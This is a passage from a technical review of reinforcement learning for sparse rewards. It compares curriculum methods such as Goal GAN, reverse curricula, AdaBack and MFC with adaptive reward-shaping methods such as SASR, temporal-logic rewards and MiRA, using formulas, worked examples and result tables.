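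Milestones defined by state can still be misleading or out of reach. BEACON's collapse on ALFWorld without the outcome comparison illustrates the danger of misleading milestones. If a beginner never finds the egg, picking it up is no use as a milestone, however precisely a program can detect it. The agent then needs an easier intermediate state, such as opening the fridge, or a starting position closer to the egg.

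## How do curricula keep the goal within reach?

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and change what the agent practises. The agent can work towards an easier goal, start closer to the original one, or receive part of the solution. A curriculum orders these tasks by difficulty and gives the agent harder ones as it improves. The reward still only checks for success, so it has no milestones to become outdated. However, the designer needs a rule for choosing the next task, and most such rules use success rates.

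### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to reach any position in a maze. The agent earns 1 for getting close enough to the current goal and 0 otherwise. A beginner that receives random goals fails at nearly all of them. Their method, Goal GAN, therefore concentrates on goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reaches sometimes but not always. If $R^g(\pi_i)$ is the probability that policy $\pi_i$ reaches goal g within the time limit, these goals are

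$$\text{GOID}_i = \{g : 0.1 \le R^g(\pi_i) \le 0.9\}$$

Each round of training begins by labelling the goals from the previous round. A goal gets the label $y_g = 1$ if its observed success rate lies between the two bounds, and 0 otherwise. Most of these rates come from at most four attempts, so in practice a goal counts as intermediate if the agent has both reached it and missed it, much like a mixed group in GRPO. The exact bounds hardly matter, because with four attempts any lower bound between 0 and 0.25 and any upper bound between 0.75 and 1 give the same labels. The labels are rough, however. With four attempts, a goal with a true success rate of 50% gets the wrong label an eighth of the time.

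Next, two neural networks learn to produce new goals of this kind. The generator G turns random numbers z into a goal, and the discriminator D scores goals. Training pushes D's score towards 1 for intermediate goals, and towards −1 both for goals that were too easy or too hard and for goals that came from the generator. The generator learns to bring the scores of its own goals up to 0:

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}_g\big[y_g (D(g)-1)^2 + (1-y_g)(D(g)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(D(G(z))+1)^2\big]$$

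$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[D(G(z))^2\big]$$

Goal GAN lets the untrained policy move around and uses the places it reaches as the first goals. In later rounds, the policy trains on 200 new goals and 100 from earlier rounds, and the results provide the next labels.

In a maze with several paths, the agent's average success over all reachable goals was 1.4% in the first round, 53% in the 10th, 78% in the 30th and 98% in the 100th. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk through a U-shaped maze. Over ten runs, Goal GAN learned faster than training on random goals, and also faster than a version that did not use the labels. The second comparison is more informative because the goals in that version also spread outwards gradually. Only about 20% of the generated goals were of intermediate difficulty, but a far less efficient version that tested random goals and kept the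 intermediate ones did only slightly better.

Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, found that the goal generator was unstable in mazes with many walls and often proposed goals outside the maze. Their method, SVGG, replaces it with 100 candidate goals. One model predicts the agent's chance of success at any goal, and another learns from visited states which goals are possible. The candidates move towards possible goals of intermediate difficulty and repel one another so that they don't all gather in one place.

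In one test, a robot arm had to push a block through a maze on a table. SVGG reached 80% of the goals within 10 million steps, while MEGA, which picks goals from rarely visited regions, barely reached 50%. The two methods performed similarly where walls divided the goal space less. When Castanet and colleagues varied the target difficulty, medium and hard goals worked well, and very easy ones worked worst.

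A curriculum can also choose goals by distance instead of success rate. In *Automatic Goal Generation Using Dynamical Distance Learning*, Prakash, Mohsenin and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict how many steps separate two states, and chose goals from the visited states furthest from the start. On four simulated robot tasks, their agent learned faster than one given random goals, but on most of the tasks the two eventually performed equally well.

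### Starting near the goal

A curriculum can also keep the goal fixed and move the starting point. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to teach a simulated robot arm to put a ring on a peg and to turn a key in a lock. Their method needs only one state in which the task is complete. The arm makes 50 random moves from that state, and the states it passes through become the first starting points. The agent trains from these, and the method keeps the ones from which it succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. Random moves from those produce the next set.

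When the agent trained on starting points from the whole range at once, it succeeded from about 10% of them in the ring task and 2% in the key task. These were mostly states in which the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. Agents trained with the reverse curriculum succeeded from much further away. Without the filter for intermediate success rates, learning was slower but still better than with no curriculum.

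The method has two demanding requirements. The designer must be able to put the environment into any state, and random actions must be able to lead from the goal back to the original starting points. The second requirement rules out many phone tasks, since random taps won't restore a deleted note. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) adds that random actions are likely to miss difficult states even when they could reach them, and takes its starting points from demonstrations instead.

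Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, had shown that one demonstration can be enough. In this Atari game, the player first has to fetch a key, and an agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Their agent starts near the end of the demonstration. Once at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game, the starting point moves back a little. For the first key, the sequence looks roughly like this:

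1. The agent starts right in front of the key and needs a single jump.
2. It starts halfway up the ladder that leads to the key.
3. It starts just before a skull that it has to jump over.
4. It starts on the rope that leads down to the floor.
5. It starts where the game normally begins.

An emulated phone can restore saved states, so the same approach could work for deleting a note. Suppose the agent passes each new stage 30% of the time at first, and the starting point moves back once the agent's pass rate on that stage reaches 90%.

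| Starting point | Stages left | Success rate at first | Chance that a group of eight contains a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation dialog open | 1 | 30% | 94% |
| Note found | 2 | 27% | 92% |
| Notes app open | 3 | 24% | 89% |
| Home screen | 4 | 22% | 86% |

Without the curriculum, the figures for the home screen would be 0.81% and 6%, as in the original example. The advantage grows with task length. If a task requires choosing correctly between two actions N times in a row, a random agent needs about 2^N attempts to succeed once. With a starting point that moves back, the total effort grows only with N². For N = 20, that is roughly a million compared with a few hundred. Salimans and Chen confirmed this pattern in a toy problem.

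In the full game, their agent scored 74,500 points, against the demonstrator's 71,500. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature the researchers hadn't known about. But this was a single run that took two weeks on 128 GPUs, and the policy was fragile. When the game repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. The researchers also couldn't find settings that worked for the whole curriculum in Gravitar or Pitfall. They tried moving the starting point on a fixed schedule, but found that tying it to the agent's success was crucial in difficult games. *Go-Explore* (2019) later extended the method to ten demonstrations of Montezuma's Revenge, with a separate starting point and success rate for each.

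### Learning progress

A success rate near 50% doesn't guarantee that the agent can improve. Suppose one of the goals is to guess a coin flip. The agent succeeds half the time however long it practises, so a rule that prefers success rates near 50% will keep choosing this goal. Learning progress avoids the problem by measuring the change in the success rate over the last k rounds:

$$LP_t(g) = p_t(g) - p_{t-k}(g)$$

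The numbers below are illustrative.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Find a note | 5% | 20% | +15 points |
| Open the notes app | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Change a calendar entry | 90% | 70% | −20 points |

The 50% rule picks the coin flip, while a rule based on learning progress picks finding a note. A rule based on the absolute value of learning progress picks the calendar entry, because the agent is forgetting that task.

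Goal GAN has no protection against goals decided by chance, such as the result of a coin flip. Florensa and colleagues assume that if a goal is reachable, some policy can reach it reliably. This is reasonable for positions in a maze but not for events the agent can't control. Castanet and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for SVGG and suggest that larger environments with random events will need a separate estimate of uncertainty.

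Learning progress is hard to measure reliably because it subtracts one noisy estimate from another. If the agent guesses eight coin flips before a round of training and eight after it, the two success rates will differ about 80% of the time, typically by around 25 points. A rule based on so few attempts would still choose the coin flip often. With 100 attempts each time, the typical difference falls to 7 points, but this requires over twelve times as many attempts.

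Florensa and colleagues compared the two rules on their four-legged robot. The learning curves were very similar, but the learning-progress rule needed extra attempts to measure success before and after each update. This is a fair reason to prefer the simpler rule for walking to different positions. However, none of the goals depended on pure chance, so the experiment didn't test the situation where learning progress should help most.

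### Supplying part of the solution

A language model can start near the goal by beginning with part of a correct solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdaBack, which adjusts the revealed share separately for each problem. It keeps a range of possible shares, initially from 0 to 1, and draws one at random. If the model's average reward reaches a threshold, that share becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to 0. Otherwise, the share becomes the new lower limit, so the model gets more help next time.

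One test of AdaBack used an artificial task with 16 steps. At each step, the model writes one bit freely and then a second bit that depends on the input, the free bit and the previous result. A random answer is entirely correct about once in 65,536 attempts. With 1,024 training examples, a 1-billion-parameter model learned the task in under 700 iterations of AdaBack. When the model first imitated the examples and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, its reward stayed at 0.1, which it got for the correct format alone. R3, an earlier method that mixes solutions cut at different points, reached a reward of 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

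The gains on ordinary maths problems were smaller. On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, the same model reached 39.2% with AdaBack, 36.7% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and 41.5% with R3. AdaBack gave no benefit when a model could already solve nearly all the training problems after brief ordinary training.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, applied the idea only to problems that give GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Out of 2,000 competition problems, they selected 147 that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times in a row. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the full set, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of them. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers measured how the untrained model did with different shares of them as hints:

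| Share of the solution revealed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

Even a quarter of the solution made many problems useful for training. Their method, Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), keeps only an upper limit on the number of revealed steps. It lowers the limit when at least half of the eight attempts succeed with a shorter hint, and never raises it. Suppose a solution has ten steps and both methods happen to reveal the same number each time:

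| Steps revealed | Successes | AdaBack's next range | MFC's next range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 of 8 | 0–7 | 0–7 |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | 3–7 | 0–7 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 0–4 | 0–4 |

After the failure in the second row, AdaBack stops trying the problem without a hint until the next success, while MFC still tries it without a hint one time in eight. Zhu and Han argue that practice without hints matters because the model will have none when it is tested. By the end of training, about 60% of MFC's practice was without hints, compared with 40% of AdaBack's.

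They trained the curricula on 128 of the unsolved problems and compared average scores on nine benchmarks:

| Training | Problems | 1.7B model | 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8% | 22.9% |
| GRPO without hints | 2,000 | 44.3% | 31.3% |
| Fixed mixture of shares | 128 | 45.2% | 30.6% |
| AdaBack | 128 | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| MFC | 128 | 47.3% | 34.0% |

The comparison with GRPO isn't entirely fair, because only the curricula had access to the stronger model's solutions. But imitating those solutions directly brought the larger model to only 39.8%, so the extra information doesn't explain the result by itself. The fixed mixture used the same solutions, which makes it the fairest baseline for testing whether adapting the hints helps. MFC beat it by 2.1 points with the larger model and 3.4 with the smaller one. Several of the benchmarks are small, with 30 problems or fewer. On new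 problems from the same source as the training set, GRPO was still slightly ahead with both models.

The curriculum also widened the range of problems the model could solve, which Koyluoglu's method for selecting problems didn't do. Given 256 attempts at each of 90 competition problems, the larger model solved 70.0% at least once after MFC, 60.0% after GRPO and 57.8% before training. Zhu and Han didn't test the method on agents that act over many steps.

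### When hints leave nothing behind

Success with a hint doesn't always carry over to solving problems without one. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a model received hints on how to set up a problem, and the chance of getting one fell steadily to zero over 60 training steps. Early on, attempts with a hint scored 0.13 higher, but the model didn't learn to produce the information in the hints itself. The final model was only 0.009 better than one trained without hints, well within the margin of error, and training with a generic block of text that contained no hint worked about as well.

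One possible reason is that the hints faded on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model was ready. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) also withdraws its hints after a set number of attempts at each problem. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) instead reveals or hides one more segment of the solution each epoch, depending on whether the model can currently solve the problem. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show that timing is the cause.

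The content of a hint may matter as much as its length. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that a success transfers better to attempts without a hint when it depends less on the hint, and trains a second model to write hints accordingly. A longer hint also doesn't always make a problem easier. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), on 68–75% of problems, revealing more of the reasoning sometimes turned success back into failure, apparently because the extra steps were distracting. This is a problem for AdaBack, which reveals more after a failure.

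### How high should the threshold be?

Salimans and Chen move the starting point back when the success rate reaches 20%, while MFC requires 50%. Few researchers have tested how much this threshold matters. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *DECHRL*, using an agent that learns a separate policy for each subgoal in a simplified version of Minecraft. To mine silver ore, the agent first has to collect wood and stone, make a stick and build a stone pickaxe. Once it achieves a subgoal more than half the time, it can use that subgoal as a step toward later ones.

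A lower threshold made later subgoals harder to achieve, because they depended on unreliable earlier steps. With a higher threshold, some subgoals didn't qualify in the time available, which delayed everything that depended on them. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. They compared thresholds on one task and report the results only as learning curves, so the comparison supports a moderate threshold but not 0.5 in particular.

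If a task needs four subgoals in a row and the agent achieves each one half the time, it completes the whole chain 6% of the time. At 90% each, it completes the chain 66% of the time, but it has to practise much longer before it can move on. The agent's success rate on a subgoal can still rise after it passes the threshold, however. In another experiment on the same task, the agent ended up building the pickaxe and mining the ore in 99% of attempts.

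A threshold also has to allow for luck. If the model's true success rate with a given hint is 30%, it will succeed in at least four of eight attempts about 19% of the time. MFC would then make that hint the longest it ever gives for the problem. If the model couldn't solve the problem with anything shorter, it would get useful practice only when MFC drew the longest hint, which is one time in eight if that hint has seven steps. AdaBack's upper limit doesn't rise again either, but each failure raises its lower limit, so it returns to the longest hint more often. A designer could require at least four successes in two groups of eight in a row, which would reduce the chance of lowering the limit by luck to about 4% for any given pair of groups.

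### Keeping mastered goals

An agent that moves on to harder goals may lose the ability to reach earlier ones. Neural networks are prone to this because training on one goal changes weights that other goals depend on. According to Zhu and Han's review of earlier work, curricula that move all problems to the next stage at once can cause sharp drops in performance and weaken skills from earlier stages.

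Curricula usually guard against forgetting by having the agent keep practising some old goals. Goal GAN takes a third of its goals from earlier rounds, and stores a goal only if it is far enough from those already in memory, so that goals from one part of the maze don't dominate. The reverse curriculum by Florensa and colleagues takes 100 of its 300 starting points from earlier rounds. Replaying old goals and starting points takes a third of the agent's practice even if it has forgotten nothing, but it keeps the success counts for old goals up to date.

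SVGG returns to old goals when it runs out of new ones. Once the agent seems to have mastered every goal, the candidate goals spread out evenly, and the agent practises more on any it now misses. Castanet and colleagues tested this by adding walls partway through training. SVGG eventually matched the success rate it reached when the walls were there from the start, while Goal GAN and MEGA levelled off below the rates they reached under that condition.

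DECHRL reduces interference by giving each subgoal its own policy. Zhao and colleagues also tested two methods without such a hierarchy, using the correct order of subgoals as a curriculum. Both reached later subgoals than they had without the curriculum, but their success on the full task stayed close to zero. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, but they didn't measure how well the agents still performed the earlier subgoals, so the later ones may instead have been too difficult.

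## How can shaping rewards be adjusted as the agent learns?

Reward shaping adds rewards without changing the task. The phone agent still has to delete the note from the home screen, but it earns extra rewards for promising states or steps. Which states are promising depends partly on what the agent can already do, so an extra reward that works early in training can later be too large, too small or in the wrong place. Designers can recalculate these extra rewards during training using success counts, a formula that describes the task, a model that checks subgoals, or a ranking of the agent's own rollouts.

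### Success rates as rewards

SASR, which Ma and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, rewards the agent for being in states that often appear in successful rollouts. The reward in state s is

$$R(s) = R_{\text{task}}(s) + \lambda f(p), \qquad p \sim \text{Beta}\big(1 + N_S(s),\; 1 + N_F(s)\big)$$

where $N_S(s)$ and $N_F(s)$ count how often the state has appeared in successful and failed rollouts. SASR draws a success rate p at random from the Beta posterior, f stretches it to a chosen range, and the weight λ is 0.6 by default.

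A robot's joints almost never return to exactly the same position, so exact counts would stay close to zero. SASR therefore uses kernel density estimation, in which every stored state adds a fraction of a count that depends on its distance from s:

$$K(s, s_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s - s_j \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right), \qquad h = 0.2$$

An identical state adds 1, a state at a distance of 0.2 adds 0.61, and one at a distance of 0.6 adds only 0.01.

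Calculating this for every pair of states is slow. SASR approximates it with random Fourier features, which turn each state into a list of M = 1,000 cosines with random frequencies W and random shifts b:

$$z(s) = \sqrt{2/M}\,\cos(W^\top s + b), \qquad K(s, s_j) \approx z(s)^\top z(s_j)$$

The comparisons then become matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a point, this cut training time from 11.1 hours to 7.1, compared with 5.4 hours without shaping.

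After each rollout, SASR stores about a tenth of the states in a success buffer or a failure buffer. The agent learns from a large memory of past steps, and each time it reuses a step, SASR draws a new reward for it using the latest success and failure counts. The same step can therefore get a reward of 0.5 early in training and 0.05 later.

The paper describes the counts inconsistently. In the pseudocode, SASR adds up the similarities. In the text, it averages them within each buffer and multiplies by the total number of states observed. Suppose the buffers hold 1,000 states from successes and 99,000 from failures, and the starting position has an average similarity of 0.02 to the states in each. The pseudocode gives 20 successes and 1,980 failures, a success rate of 1%. The text gives 2,000 of each, a success rate of 50% with almost no uncertainty. Both versions rank states in the same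 order, but only the pseudocode version estimates how often the agent succeeds.

### Why SASR explores early and settles later

Suppose one state has 6 successes in 10 and another has 4 in 10. Their posteriors overlap enough that the second state gets the higher reward in about one draw in five. With 600 and 400 successes in 1,000, the posteriors are so narrow that this almost never happens. The rewards are therefore noisy at first, which pushes the policy in varied directions, and become steady as the counts grow.

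The starting values of the posterior also encourage exploration. An unvisited state has an average estimated success rate of 1/2, well above that of a state with several failures and no successes. Until the agent first succeeds, SASR in effect gives it a bonus for visiting new states.

Ma and colleagues tested the random draws by replacing them with the plain success rate, $N_S / (N_S + N_F)$, and performance fell on all six tasks they tried. However, this change also removes the starting values, so the rate is zero in every failed state before the first success and undefined in an unvisited one. Using the posterior mean instead would remove only the noise and keep the bonus for new states, which would show whether the noise or the bonus matters.

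SASR also has no way of forgetting, so the rewards settle partly on the record of older policies.

Another weakness is that SASR rewards the agent for staying in a good state as well as for reaching it. If 95% of rollouts that open the phone's confirmation dialog succeed, each step with the dialog open earns about 0.57 (with draws between 0 and 1), so two such steps earn more than the reward of 1 for deleting the note. Rollouts that run out of time would lower the dialog's success rate, but an agent that waited and deleted the note just before the time limit would earn the rewards for both waiting and deleting.

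### How well SASR works

Ma and colleagues trained agents on 14 tasks: four with simulated ant-like and humanoid robots, four with a robot arm, five Atari games, and a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They compared SASR with ten baselines, seven of which also shape rewards, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. SASR had the best average return on ten tasks, tied on two and came second on two. The table shows the six tasks on which they also tested changes to the method.

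| Task | SASR | Best baseline | No random draw | Every state stored | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant stands up | 94.9 | 90.5 | 54.5 | 45.7 | 3.2 |
| Ant reaches a distant target | 139.8 | 115.7 | 92.8 | 70.1 | 80.7 |
| Humanoid stands up | 79.8 | 76.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 28.9 |
| Humanoid stays standing | 195.8 | 195.0 | 185.0 | 195.0 | 194.9 |
| Arm reaches a point | 170.2 | 187.9 | 110.3 | 154.3 | 74.2 |
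| Arm pushes an object | 167.1 | 166.9 | 86.8 | 3.0 | 192.1 |

Several of SASR's leads are tiny, such as 167.1 to 166.9. They are weak evidence that SASR is better, because most of the standard errors in the paper are 0.0, which can hardly reflect the variation between ten training runs. The lead on the distant-target task is more convincing.

SASR is also sensitive to its settings, although the paper describes it as insensitive to them. Storing every state instead of a tenth of them reduced the pushing score from 167.1 to 3.0, apparently because many near-identical states made the estimates too certain too soon. Storing only one state in a hundred reduced the score to 1.8, and changing the distance scale h from 0.2 to 1 reduced it to zero. A designer would probably need to do a good deal of tuning for a new task.

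On the reaching task, SASR scored lower than ReLara, in which a second agent learns to supply the rewards. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to ReLara's rewards, which can depend on the action as well as the state, and suggest that SASR's could too. But when they included the action in SASR's counts, its score on this task fell to 152.0, so their explanation is doubtful.

In the Atari games, each state is an image of 84 × 84 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, two images that differ by 0.1 in just 100 pixels have a similarity of about 0.000004. Unless images repeat almost exactly, SASR's counts stay near zero and its rewards remain close to random. SASR may still help in these games, but perhaps more through its noise than through its success rates.

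### Moving the reward to the next unfinished stage

Some tasks come with a precise description of their stages. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) describes such tasks in linear temporal logic, a notation for which events must happen and in what order. In its example, a robot on a grid must collect a blue flag and an orange flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one.

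A program translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages connected by events. This one has five stages: no flag yet, blue collected, orange collected, failed and finished. The distance to completion is 0 for the finished stage, 1 with one flag collected, 2 with no flag and 15 after a failure. The agent's reward for moving forward is the reduction in distance, so each flag is worth 1.

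These distances come from the formula alone. They depend on what share of the possible combinations of events triggers each move between stages. The 2 for having no flag even corresponds to collecting both flags in the same step, which the robot can't do. The distances say nothing about where the flags are, and this can lead the agent astray. With a discount factor of 0.9, three possible routes have these returns:

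| Route | Return at first | Return after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Blue flag at step 10, orange flag never | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Orange flag at step 16, another blue flag at step 20 | 0.34 | 13.85 |
| Yellow flag at step 5 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the route with the highest discounted return never finishes the task, because one flag at step 10 is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.39, while two later flags, at steps 16 and 20, are together worth 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ = 0.34.

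The method measures the success rate after every N episodes. If the rate is below a threshold, the method finds the most advanced stage that the current policy reaches and adds a constant θ to the distance of that stage and of every stage at least as far from completion. For example, if the agent collects only the blue flag and θ = 100, the distance with no flag rises from 2 to 102 and the distance with one flag rises from 1 to 101, while the distance of the finished stage stays at 0. The reward for the first flag is still 102 − 101 = 1, but the reward for the second rises from 1 to 101. The update raises the reward for reaching the next stage without changing the rewards for earlier progress.

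In this example, adding 0.35 would have been enough to make the complete route the best. But if the agent reaches the next stage only rarely or late in the episode, the constant has to be much larger. Kwon and colleagues prove that with a large enough θ, a finite number of updates produces a reward whose best policy gets as far through the task as possible. In the worst case in their proof, θ must exceed

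$$\frac{\sigma}{p\,\gamma^{H-1}}$$

where σ is the current gap in return between the two policies, p is the probability of the successful path, and H is the episode length. With p = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and 25 steps, θ has to exceed about 1,250 times the gap.

The proof concerns the best policy for each reward, which an agent may not find. If the robot never reaches the second flag, it learns nothing from a reward of 101 for reaching it. Progress is also defined so that a policy that completes the task in only 5% of episodes already counts as reaching the finished stage. The update then adds θ to every distance, including that of the finished stage, so the rewards stay the same. The update therefore helps only an agent that never finishes the task.

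Kwon and colleagues also tried a version with a penalty for every step spent in the same stage. Before the first update, the best of the three routes went straight into the yellow flag, because this ended the penalties soonest. Each update therefore divides the penalty's weight by θ, and after the first update the complete route was best.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds, a box of floating balls and a simulated running robot. Each had three versions: one predictable, one with random errors in movement, and one in which part of the task was impossible. The adaptive rewards generally led to better policies sooner than the baselines, which included a fixed reward of 1 for each step forward in the automaton. Fixed rewards did about as well with the running robot, whose subgoals were all equally far apart. In one grid world with random errors, two of the baselines did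 better than the adaptive rewards. Kwon and colleagues suspect that their agent settled for the nearest coffee machine, which made the rest of its route longer.

The best interval between updates depended on whether the whole task was possible. When part of it was impossible, frequent updates helped the agent settle sooner on the part it could do. When all of it was possible, longer intervals worked better because the agent had time to explore before the reward changed again.

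### Predicting progress on websites

Websites rarely come with a formula. MiRA trains web agents with subgoals that a language model writes instead. In its November version, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (not the team behind BEACON), describe the method in these steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task and a screenshot of the first page, and typically writes four subgoals. For a request to ask a sports forum about running shoes, they are to open the forum, start a new post, write it and submit it.
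2. The same model checks which subgoals the agent has completed at each step of a rollout.
3. The progress label rises in a straight line between completed subgoals, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end of a successful rollout.
4. A second language model, the potential critic, learns to predict these labels from the task, the agent's past actions and the current page.
5. The agent earns a reward for any change in predicted progress, in addition to the reward for success.

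Suppose a successful rollout has three subgoals, which the agent completes at steps 2, 4 and 6, and the agent then needs three more steps to check its work and finish. The labels for steps 1 to 4 are 0.17, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67. The last stretch runs from step 4 to step 9 instead of ending at step 6, so the label at step 7 is about 0.87 and the agent still gains something from finishing properly.

The reward at each step is

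$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)], \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

where P is the predicted progress. If it rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.075, and if it falls back, the agent loses the same amount. Before discounting, the extra rewards in a rollout can never add up to more than 0.3. An agent that stays on a promising page earns nothing for it, unlike in SASR.

During training, MiRA updates the policy, the potential critic and a separate value critic that predicts final success. It also changes the training tasks over six phases, choosing new ones similar to those the agent failed. The models that write the subgoals, check them and judge the outcome don't change. As the agent improves, MiRA adjusts its estimate of how much progress each step represents, but it doesn't rewrite the task's subgoals.

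Such a list can leave out good routes. Among rollouts from a MiRA-trained agent, 79% of those that completed every subgoal succeeded, but only 60% of successful rollouts had completed every subgoal. The rest took a different route, or the checker missed a step. Partial completion was more informative, since a successful rollout had completed a larger share of its subgoals than a failed one about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. MiRA also counts completed subgoals, so a skipped subgoal doesn't block credit for later ones, as it does in ADMIRE, which waits for the next subgoal on its list.

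These figures describe the checker's marks, not the critic's predictions. The critic learns only from successful rollouts, and its first training set also leaves out long or repetitive ones. It therefore sees few examples of an agent going wrong, so its predictions may be least reliable when the agent gets stuck.

### How much MiRA's progress reward helps

The main test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. WebRL, the strongest baseline, also adapts its training tasks to the agent's failures but rewards only the outcome.

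| Test and model | Imitation only | WebRL | MiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite, Gemma 3 12B | 30.9% | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| All 812 WebArena tasks, Gemma 3 12B | 18.8% | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 38.8% | 41.2% |

With Gemma, both methods started from the same model and had the same training budget. MiRA solved about 13 more tasks on the smaller set and 52 more on the full one. Without the potential critic, success on WebArena-Lite fell to about 35%, which suggests that the progress reward accounts for most of the gain. The Llama result is weaker evidence because the gap is 2.4 points and each score has a standard error of over 1 point. In the WebRL paper, that method's agent scored 42.4% in a different setup.

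The progress reward also has to stay small. In a separate, shorter test, success was 30.9% with α = 0, 36.4% with 0.3 and 25.5% with 0.8, so a large progress reward was worse than none. Wang and colleagues say they ran this test on held-out validation tasks, but every score matches a whole number of tasks out of 165, the size of WebArena-Lite. This suggests that they chose α on the same tasks they used for the main result.

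Keeping the two critics separate also helped. When the value critic learned to predict both the outcome and the progress rewards, it became worse at predicting success, and the agent completed 32.8% of tasks instead of 36.4%.

Training also changed how the agent failed. It got stuck in loops in about 21% of rollouts, compared with 33% after imitation alone, but it more often stopped with a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues see this as progress because the agent now reaches the end of the task. They also note that the outcome judge often accepts a rollout for reaching the right page without checking the answer, which would teach the agent to stop too soon.

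The March version, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), reported the same 43.0%. It included a second method, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its own subgoals while working and improved from 23.0% to 32.1% without training. The November version drops that method and adds the results on all 812 tasks. It also withdraws the claim that the progress reward can't divert the agent from the true goal, because MiRA doesn't meet the conditions for policy invariance.

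In both versions, the potential critic continues to train during reinforcement learning. According to the March version, this lets the rewards change as the agent improves. Neither version compares this with a critic that stays fixed after its initial training, so the experiments support rewarding predicted progress but don't show that updating the predictions matters.

### Learning a reward from ranked rollouts

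An agent can also learn a shaping reward without subgoals or a checker. In *Autonomous Reward Shaping via Self-Generated Trajectories for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Minoshima and Arai (2026) rank the agent's own rollouts by task reward. A model then learns the per-step rewards that best explain the ranking, and the agent receives these in addition to the task reward. As the agent improves, its better rollouts refine the model.

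A common way to learn from rankings is to compare two rollouts at a time. If the model's rewards add up to $S_i$ for one and $S_j$ for the other, it predicts that the first ranks higher with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{S_i}}{e^{S_i} + e^{S_j}}$$

and training adjusts the step rewards to make the correct order more probable. With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Over many comparisons, steps that occur mainly in the better rollouts gain reward. As with MileGPO, this can include steps that merely happened to occur in good rollouts.

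Minoshima and Arai tested the method on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and withheld the reward for 20 steps at a time or until the end of the episode. The baselines included novelty bonuses and a method that spreads the final reward over earlier steps. With 20-step delays, their agent learned faster than the baselines and matched or beat their final performance on most tasks. With a single reward at the end, their agent reliably reached high returns, while the baselines tended to get stuck at low ones.

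A delayed reward of this kind can still be informative. If the final reward reflects how far a robot has moved, even two poor rollouts will usually have different scores, so eight rollouts can give 28 pairs to learn from. With a yes-or-no reward, one success in eight gives only seven usable pairs, and no successes give none. The tests therefore show that rankings can help with credit assignment, but not that they help an agent find its first success.

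### What each method needs

None of the four papers uses another's method as a baseline, and their test environments barely overlap. The choice of method depends mostly on what the designer has available.

| Method | What it needs | What changes in training | Extra reward before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASR | Success and failure counts, and a useful distance between states | Estimated success rates | Random, with a higher average in new states |
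| Temporal-logic rewards | A formula, and a way to detect its events | Size of the reward for the next stage | For each completed stage |
| MiRA | A subgoal writer, a checker and some successful rollouts | Predicted progress | For predicted progress, learned from other agents or tasks |
| Ranked rollouts | Outcomes that differ between rollouts | Learned reward for each step | None if all outcomes are equal |

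SASR would be difficult to use for the phone agent because it relies on distances between states, and two screenshots can look almost identical even when one shows the right note and the other the wrong one. Temporal logic suits the four stages of deleting a note well and would reward opening the app from the first rollout. However, as with BEACON, someone would have to write detection rules for every kind of task.

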